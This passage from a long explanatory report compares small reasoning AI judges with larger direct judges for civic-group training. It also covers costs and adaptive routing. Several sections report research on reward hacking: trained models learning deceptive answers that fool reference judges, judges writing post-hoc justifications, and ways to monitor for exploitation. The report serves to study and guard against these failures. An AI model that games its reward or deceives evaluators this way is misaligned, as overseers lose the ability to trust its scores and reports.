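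Wang and colleagues saw the same decline and examined what replaced the better reasons. After the judge was trained on verdicts alone, 62 percent of its reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18 percent. They take this as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and justifies it afterwards. They call the general problem "deceptive alignment", but that term is too strong, because a judge can learn a shortcut without aiming to deceive.

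Both teams then used a reward that required a correct verdict and also depended on the judge's reasons. For Lai and colleagues' larger judge, the share with wrong reasons fell to 29.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues' judges became more accurate. Their 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0 percent after training on verdicts alone.

When Wang and colleagues scored only the judge's reasons and not its verdicts, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Giving good reasons and reaching good verdicts are evidently separate skills, so training on one does not guarantee the other.

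A civic group could collect the material for this kind of training by asking members to explain their choices. Wang and colleagues argue that this adds little work, and that people label more carefully when they have to give reasons. They also advise against having models write the reasons, because even the best models miss most of the points that people make.

Contested principles would again be a problem. For their creative writing test, Wang and colleagues had three people label each of 350 examples and kept only the 207 on which the labelers agreed. If a group's members disagree about the mother's question, the two sides will have different reasons as well as different verdicts. Training the judge on one side's reasons would teach it that the other side's are mistakes.

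### Better verdicts from inaccurate reasons

Reasoning can improve a judge's verdicts even when the reasons are wrong or incomplete. Bai and colleagues found that a model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, but the revised answers were still less harmful. An overstated criticism may direct the model to the right part of an answer. For example, if a critic wrongly calls an unkind reply illegal, the rewrite will probably be kinder.

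The example is weaker than it looks because those criticisms came from the largest model, which hardly needed them, so they may simply have done no harm. Bai and colleagues kept the criticism step anyway, partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But an inaccurate criticism that makes no noticeable difference to the revision is a poor guide to how the model produced that revision.

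Whether the written reasons need to reflect what produced the verdict depends on how the group uses them. In Constitutional AI, the preference model is trained only on the labels, not on the judge's reasoning. For training, a group can therefore tolerate bad reasons as long as the labels are right and no hidden cue pushes them consistently in one direction. But the reasons must be accurate if the group publishes them as an account of how the judge applied the public's principle.

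Imperfect reasons can still be worth reading. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions. Someone who reads that the judge preferred B for its tidy paragraphs has found a real problem, or at least a reason to look for one. Reasons that look sound are weaker evidence, because a judge can write them for a verdict it reached another way.

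Nobody can read the reasons for 180,000 labels, so a group might want a second model to check them. A small model is a bad choice because fluent reasoning easily sways weak judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* reports that some strong judges were more accurate when given the reasoning. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement with the correct marks rose from 63 to 76 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 76 to 84 percent. A group that can afford only a small judge could pay for a large model to check a few hundred sampled verdicts. The group can also run the planted-cue test without a large model and publish the result next to the judge's reasons.

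## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than on a test, because training makes a model produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) reported that when assistants were trained for too long, some replies to harmful requests became overly harsh, and others contained stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The reassurance presumably made replies look less harmful, so the assistants learned to add it to most of them.

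Bai and colleagues call this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Besides softening the labels, they tried two remedies. They reworded some principles to steer the judge away from overreactive or accusatory answers, and they drew on all 16 principles instead of using the same one for every label. Both seemed to help, though the evidence is again qualitative. A civic group would find the first remedy awkward, because fixing a fault in the training would mean rewriting a principle its members had approved.

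### Why accuracy on a fixed test is not enough

A fixed test measures how often a judge is wrong about existing answers. Suppose a judge gives too much credit to answers that end with a helpline number, because it counts this towards children's safety. If only two in a hundred test answers end that way, the flaw hardly affects the judge's accuracy on the test.

Training can amplify the same flaw. It often subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Suppose seven answers to the mother's question score 5, and an equally good one with a helpline number scores 9. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so the answer with the number gets +2.6 and the others get −0.4. The model becomes more likely to add the number, so more answers in the next round contain it, and eventually the model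 may add one even when asked about homework.

Random errors don't build up like this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of math questions, and the trained model reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word, and the trained model's accuracy ended below 1 percent, compared with 86 percent with a sound checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a judge's accuracy before training does little to predict how well it will work during training. They also cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench but trained better models.

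A test of a judge's accuracy doesn't measure how often the model being trained will write the worthless answers that the judge accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems against judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. If the model writes one kind in 1 percent of its answers and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, that kind earns about 1.5 undeserved rewards in a round of 256 answers. A kind that the model writes in only 0.1 percent of its answers earns about 0.2, even if the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product.

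When Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate one more often. It exploited the judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs and the one with 93.3 percent in only one. However, the researchers had first taught the model to write worthless answers, because it almost never did so by itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which flaws a model exploits first than about how often models exploit judges.

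### Direct and reasoning judges compared in training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, borrowed their design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One strong judge serves as the standard of quality, and a weaker one does the training:

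1. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, reasoning at length each time.
2. Liu and colleagues fitted Qwen3 models to these scores. Direct judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only the scores. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning and then had reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference.
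3. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the fitted judges, for up to 1,200 steps. The judge scored every new answer itself, with no preference model in between.
4. The reference judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most models trained against a direct judge eventually got close to the top score from that judge. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then collapsed. Larger direct judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Neither did penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point.

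The reference judge's scores kept rising for models trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, and then much faster. By this measure, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned was far more useful in training than a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered directly. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was apparently too small. Models trained against it still got worse, though less severely than those trained against the direct judge of the same size.

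The failure of the direct judges matters for Constitutional AI because its preference model also scores answers without reasoning. The direct judges had learned from the scores of a large reasoning judge, so a preference model trained on a reasoning judge's labels would be in much the same position. A group could therefore use reasoning to label the data and still end up with a reward that is easy to exploit.

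### Judges with equal agreement and different results

Liu and colleagues varied the judges further to find out what made the difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge before it was used in training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 100 when two judges always give the same score and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Fitted judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores during training |
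|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Fell back badly |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed |
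| 8B, copied reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Three of these judges had an agreement of about 86 but produced three different results. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge with rubrics failed, even though it had the highest agreement and anyone choosing by a fixed test would have picked it.

That judge had a separate rubric for every prompt, written by the reference judge. The rubrics were informative, raising the agreement of an ordinary Qwen3-14B from 42 to 61 before any fitting, but the trained models still exploited the fitted judge. This is a serious problem for the view that small judges do best with good criteria and direct verdicts, because most of the evidence for that view comes from fixed tests.

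Reasoning before scoring was not enough by itself, since the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone also did it. The successful judges had first learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning. The reinforcement learning that followed mainly reduced badly formatted replies, from 5–10 percent to under 1 percent. Models trained against an ordinary Qwen3-4B, with thinking on but without further training, improved very little. A group that downloads a small reasoning model and uses it as a judge is closest to this case.

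Longer reasoning was associated with better results, but the experiment doesn't separate two possible causes. A judge that writes 982 tokens does more computation than one that writes 43, and it has also copied far more of the reference judge's reasoning.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with judges that choose between two answers, which is closer to Constitutional AI's format. The direct judge agreed with the reference judge 90.0 percent of the time, and the reasoning judge 94.8 percent. The model trained against the direct judge again exploited it. The model trained against the reasoning judge again received scores from the reference judge that kept rising during training.

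### High scores from deceptive answers

When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising scores, they found that the models had learned to deceive the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. They saw the same deceptive strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they read from a Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The reference judge's instructions already warned against answers designed to win high marks. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

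The strategy worked on other judges too. The same Llama model scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Of the 28 models used for comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4. The Llama model scored just 39.1 on the benchmark's hard technical prompts, but another Llama model, trained against the judge that compares answers, scored 86.2, almost as high as o3. The other two models trained against reasoning judges did not do as well on the benchmark.

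The models exploited both kinds of judge. Models trained against a direct judge exploited errors that the reference judge did not share, so it marked them down. The rising scores of models trained against a reasoning judge came from exploiting errors that the reference judge did share. Gupta and Joshi also read the experiment as showing that reasoning judges moved the exploitation to the reference judge.

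The small judge seems to have inherited the large judge's standard and its blind spots. The answers that exploited the judges that reasoned without copying did not fool the reference judge, which supports this explanation. But the deceptive answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which did not teach the small judges, so part of the weakness is probably common among AI judges. As with the small judges trained on large models' labels, reasoning did not remove the need for a large model, which here had to supply both the scores and the reasoning.

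The reasoning judges may still have helped. The models took much longer to find a strategy that worked on them, and the slow rise in scores over the first several hundred steps could reflect real improvement. AI judges supplied all the scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement was real. The experiment also used general rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. If a group's members were divided over a principle, they would have no agreed reference judge to compare with.

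### Whether a larger judge holds up better

Later work supports Liu and colleagues' finding that larger direct judges resist hacking for longer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school math, using judges that only marked answers correct or incorrect. The judges' acceptance rate rose wherever Wang recorded it, but the model's average accuracy gain was no more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge.

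Wang found that larger judges within a family lost less of their original ability to reject wrong answers during training. With the smaller model, the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 percent of that ability, the one with 3 billion lost 82 percent and the one with 7 billion lost 37 percent. Size didn't predict the loss well across families, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge lost 67 percent and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge lost 85 percent. These runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, so the larger judges might have lost more in a run as long as Liu and colleagues'.

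*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to judging answers against written principles. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three leading models from different companies also checked the answers against the same criteria. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited as judge, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

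This is good evidence for paying for a stronger judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because gpt-oss-120b also reasons at length and GPT-4o-mini does not. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. In a third of all cases, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. This mistake is easy to make with a principle that demands safety, privacy and no lecturing.

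Even training against the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers. On the medical questions, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78 percent when they judged overall quality without the criteria. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues note that 90 percent of the weight in the criteria was for including something. Such a checklist could easily push a model towards the lectures that parents wanted to avoid, because a ban on lecturing requires leaving something out.

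### Noticing the exploitation

Researchers usually detect exploitation by watching for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this method and warns that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this method would have missed the deception because both judges gave the deceptive answers high scores. Using several judges from different companies is a better check, though they can also share weaknesses.

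Other researchers try to make the judge harder to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has two copies of a model argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, and finds that this reduces exploitation on math problems, where the researchers could check the answers. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) keeps training the judge alongside the model so that the judge can adapt to new kinds of answers. It also identifies the judge's capacity as a key factor, so the method may help less for a group that can afford only a small judge.

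The easiest check is for people to read what the trained model writes, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the deception. If a fault appears in one answer in ten, a random sample of 50 answers will miss it only about 0.5 percent of the time. Members would need to keep reading new samples throughout training, because a model can improve for hundreds of steps before it finds a strategy that deceives the judge.

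## What reasoning costs compared with a larger judge

A group that cannot run a large judge needs to know whether a small one that reasons takes less compute. Counting arithmetic operations gives a first estimate. A language model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it reads or writes.

If the conversation, the principle and the two answers total 1,200 tokens, a judge with 8 billion parameters needs 1.9 × 10¹³ operations (2 × 8 billion × 1,200) for a direct verdict. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues trained wrote 982 tokens on average, which would bring the total to 3.5 × 10¹³. The table extends this to 182,831 comparisons, one for each prompt in Constitutional AI's pool, assuming a processor that steadily performs 10¹⁴ operations per second.

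| Judge | Operations per comparison | Operations for 182,831 comparisons | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, direct | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 10 hours |
| 8B, reasoning | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 18 hours |
| 70B, direct | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 85 hours |
| 70B, reasoning | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 155 hours |

Reasoning nearly doubles the small judge's work, which is within the range of 1.3 to 4.3 times that Jayarao and colleagues measured. The total is still only a fifth of what the large judge needs to answer directly. The small judge loses this advantage when its reasoning reaches a certain length:

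break-even reasoning tokens = prompt tokens × (large size / small size − 1)

Here that is 1,200 × (70/8 − 1), or 9,300 tokens, which is enough for nine chains of 982 tokens if the judge reads the prompt only once, or four if it rereads the prompt for each chain. Both are far fewer than the dozens of chains needed for a precise soft label.

The advantage also depends on the large judge being much larger. Against a direct judge with 14 billion parameters, the break-even point is 900 tokens, so even a single chain of 982 tokens exceeds it.

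### Why reasoning takes longer than the count suggests

A model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to write its reasoning one token at a time. For every token it writes, the processor has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory.

At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter judge takes up 16 gigabytes. If the processor can fetch 2,000 gigabytes per second, the judge takes 0.2 seconds to read the prompt and about 7.9 seconds to write 982 tokens. The 70-billion-parameter judge reads the same prompt in 1.7 seconds, given a machine with enough memory. The small judge therefore takes almost five times as long as the large one, even though it does a fifth of the computation.

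A server can offset much of this by judging many comparisons together, since it then fetches the parameters once for all of them. But each comparison needs its own memory for intermediate results on every token so far. Writing 982 tokens after a 1,200-token prompt increases that memory by 82 percent, so fewer comparisons fit on the machine at once.

The small judge's clearest advantage is that it needs less memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter judge needs 140 gigabytes, far more than most laptops have. Compressing the parameters reduces the memory both judges need. A group with one ordinary computer may be unable to run the large judge, but it can leave a small one reasoning overnight.

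A judge that reasons first might need many nights to get through a set of judgments on a laptop. On a shared laptop, Subramanian measured a median of 117 seconds and 3,319 written tokens per judgment for Qwen3.5-4B with thinking on. Kev-4B, the decision model of the same size, took 0.70 seconds. Qwen3.5-4B therefore took about 170 times as long, although with a 1,200-token prompt it would need less than four times as many operations.

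At these speeds, judging 182,831 comparisons one after another would take Kev-4B about 36 hours and Qwen3.5-4B about 248 days. In a week, Qwen3.5-4B could judge about 5,000. Subramanian does not regard the measurements as a controlled comparison, because other jobs were using the laptop. Running several judgments at once would also shorten both times. Even so, a group running Qwen3.5-4B on its own laptop would be limited to a few thousand comparisons.

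### What providers charge

Commercial prices reflect the extra cost of writing tokens. Per million tokens, OpenAI charges $0.10 for reading and $0.50 for writing with GPT-6 Luna, $2 and $10 with GPT-6 Sol, and $10 and $50 with GPT-6 Astra. Writing costs five times as much as reading with all three models. If the same ratio held for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter judges, the break-even point would fall from 9,300 reasoning tokens to 1,860, which is less than the length of two reasoning chains.

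Labeling 182,831 comparisons with a 1,200-token prompt would cost about $112 if Luna reasoned for 982 tokens each time. Sol would cost about $439 just to read the prompts, and Astra about $2,194. Astra would cost more in practice, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from low to max and none that turns reasoning off. According to the same page, OpenAI charges half price for work submitted in batches, which suits labeling because nobody is waiting for each verdict.

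Providers also discount text that many prompts share, such as a charter. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal reading price for it with these models, and Anthropic charges a twentieth with Claude Opus 5.5. This favors direct judges, because providers still charge full price for the reasoning that a reasoning judge writes each time.

Subramanian's costs are based on the tokens actually used. The table uses the LLMBar figures for the same 182,831 comparisons, since judging LLMBar is more like applying a principle than judging JudgeBench is.

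| Judge | Accuracy on LLMBar | Cost per 1,000 judgments | Cost for 182,831 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, direct | 71.0 | $0.04 | $7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, direct | 73.9 | $0.07 | $13 |
| Kev-4B, checklist | 81.1 | $0.22 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6, direct | 87.4 | $1.00 | $183 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 90.1 | $1.80 | $329 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 91.3 | $4.19 | $766 |

The GPT-5.6 figures assume the Terra version's price, which OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists as $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written. JudgeBench's prompts are longer, and running GPT-5.6 on them at these prices would cost $602 for direct verdicts and $1,236 with reasoning.

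At these prices, a civic group may not be limited to a small judge. For a few hundred dollars, it could label a dataset once using direct verdicts from a much stronger model. The small judge might not even be cheaper. If a provider charged Luna's price for Qwen3.5-4B, the model's median reasoning chain of 3,319 tokens would cost $1.66 per 1,000 judgments, not counting the prompt. On LLMBar, direct verdicts from GPT-5.6 cost less than that and are slightly more accurate. A provider might well charge less for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the price would have to be a good deal lower for the small judge to save much money.

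A patients' association may still prefer a small judge because it does not want to send private conversations to a company. A group may also want a judge that no provider can change or withdraw. These are good reasons to run a model locally, but they have little to do with how much each verdict costs.

### How much a reference answer saves

A group can also have a large model reason once and use a small one to judge. Subramanian tested this by picking the best of sixteen answers to questions with a single right answer. One reference answer from GPT-5.6 and sixteen direct judgments by Jev, a decision model, cost $0.0051 per prompt. Having GPT-5.6 reason about each of the sixteen answers cost $0.0827, and having Opus 5.5 do the same cost $0.1308. The answer that Jev ranked first was correct 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 91.2 percent for GPT-5.6 and 94.6 percent for Opus.

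Most of this 94 percent saving comes from sharing one reference among sixteen answers. On JudgeBench, each reference served only one comparison, as it would in Constitutional AI. A thousand JudgeBench judgments cost $4.47 using Kev-4B with a reference and $6.76 using GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The saving was only about a third, and Kev-4B was five points less accurate.

### Labeling once or judging throughout training

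When a group labels a dataset once, as in Constitutional AI, the judge's delay hardly matters because the comparisons are independent. But if the judge supplies the reward during training, each training step has to wait for its verdicts.

Liu and colleagues used a judge in this second way. They trained on 32 GPUs and ran the reasoning judge on another 32. A run of 1,200 steps lasted about 120 hours, so judging alone used around 3,840 GPU-hours. The judge evaluated at least 1,024 answers per step and gave at least 1.2 million verdicts in total, nearly seven times as many as labeling Constitutional AI's pool would take.

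The reasoning judge also took more computation to train. Based on the times and settings that Liu and colleagues report, a direct judge took roughly 80 to 160 processor-hours, while a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,520, mostly for reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the computation used by the large model to write the scores and reasoning that the judges learned from.

Comparing answers in pairs made training about six times slower than scoring them one at a time. Each prompt had eight answers, which need eight scores but make 28 pairs. At a sixth of the speed, a 120-hour run would take about a month. For this reason, Liu and colleagues did not run larger experiments with pairs.

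A direct judge would have been much cheaper to run, but the models trained against direct judges learned to exploit them, so choosing one to save money would have produced a worse model. For a group with little money, the practical choice is to label once, possibly with a large judge, and spend the rest on paying people to read the trained model's answers.

### Reasoning only where it helps

Since reasoning changes nothing in many comparisons, a group could pay for it only where it is likely to improve the verdict. Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing) to make that choice. It is a small network that reads a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers, then chooses between a direct and a reasoned verdict. Its basic objective is:

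maximize the share of correct verdicts, subject to average cost ≤ C

The budget C limits the average number of tokens the judge uses per comparison, with a direct verdict counting as 1. If a reasoned verdict uses 5 times as many tokens as a direct one and C is 2, the router can use reasoning for a quarter of the comparisons, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.

Training applies the token budget as a penalty, λ, on extra tokens. Roughly, the router should choose reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds λ times the number of extra tokens. Suppose λ is 0.04 per unit of tokens and reasoning uses 4 extra units, so the gain has to exceed 0.16. The router should then choose reasoning if it raises the chance of a correct verdict from 0.70 to 0.90, but not if it raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. Training raises λ when the router exceeds the budget and lowers it towards zero when the budget is large.

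A router can go wrong when new comparisons differ from those it learned on. A group might train it on short questions about school rules and then use it on long medical conversations, where reasoning costs more. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by planning for the worst case among all reweighted versions of the training data within a set distance of the original. In practice, each training example gets one weight for accuracy and another for cost:

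accuracy weight ∝ exp((average correctness − correctness) / τ)

cost weight ∝ exp((cost − average cost) / τ)

Correctness is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. When τ is 1, a wrong verdict counts e (about 2.7) times as much as a right one. The second formula gives expensive comparisons more weight, so the router overestimates its spending and leaves a margin. A smaller τ strengthens both safeguards.

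The two guards helped in different situations. When the new comparisons took less compute to reason about than those in the training set, every version of the router stayed within budget, and the accuracy guard gave the best results. When they took more, the version with only the cost guard reliably stayed within budget but lost some accuracy. Zhang and colleagues turned the cost guard off for their main benchmark tests, so those results are little evidence of how well it works.

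The table shows results for two 8-billion-parameter judges based on Llama 3.1, one that judges directly and one trained to reason. The random router chose reasoning by chance at a similar overall rate.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 67.3 | 1.00 |
| Random, budget 2 | 73.0 | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget 2 | 79.4 | 2.05 |
| Random, budget 3 | 76.1 | 3.15 |
| RACER, budget 3 | 80.9 | 2.89 |
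| Always reasoning | 79.9 | 4.12 |

With a budget of 2, RACER achieved 96 percent of the gain from reasoning for about a third of the extra cost. With a budget of 3, it beat constant reasoning, which is possible because reasoning sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. The "direct" judge, whose cost is counted as 1, also wrote a short explanation, so a verdict alone would cost less than 1. RACER's saving over constant reasoning still holds.

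Routing helps less when a judge's reasoning is very long. Qwen3-1.7B used 19 times as many tokens when it reasoned, so an average budget of four times its tokens without reasoning would let it reason on only about one comparison in six. The judges also could not replace the router. When Zhang and colleagues asked three Qwen3 judges whether they needed to reason, each answered yes more than 99 percent of the time.

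The money spent on reasoning could instead pay for a larger judge on the uncertain cases. Subramanian had pplx-decider, a decision model with 27 billion parameters, judge LLMBar comparisons first and send those it was least confident about to Opus 5.5. It sent 17 percent and matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7 percent at 21 percent of the cost. Kev-4B, which is worse at recognizing its own errors, had to send 80 percent to reach 91.0 percent, which saved little. On RewardBench 2, a confidence threshold chosen on sample questions failed for Jev, which sent nothing to Opus and stayed 8.5 points behind it. A group would need a few hundred labeled examples of its own to set the threshold.

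### Whether a router would notice a contested principle

RACER learned from about 40,000 comparisons, each with one reference label, and its reward depended only on whether the verdict matched that label. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 for answer B to the mother's question, and the label records B. If the judge picks B with or without reasoning, the router learns that reasoning doesn't help. It learns the same from a stranger's request for a child's home address, where nearly everyone agrees. It would choose a direct verdict for both, with no sign that the group is divided on the mother's question.

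A direct verdict may be better for the divided case because it can at least produce a soft label. But if reasoning moves the judge from A to B, the router will treat the change as a correction and spend compute on it, and the resulting label is likely to give the minority view even less weight. AdaGuard chooses when to reason based on disagreement between models, which is probably closer to what the group needs.

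The group could also change the reward, since RACER's method does not require it to be correctness. The judge could output a probability both with and without reasoning, and the group could score each probability by its squared distance from members' votes. The router would then learn where reasoning brings the judge closer to the group's actual split. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and it would require votes on many comparisons. As a smaller first step, members could vote on a few hundred comparisons, and the group could check how often the router chooses reasoning on the ones where members disagree.
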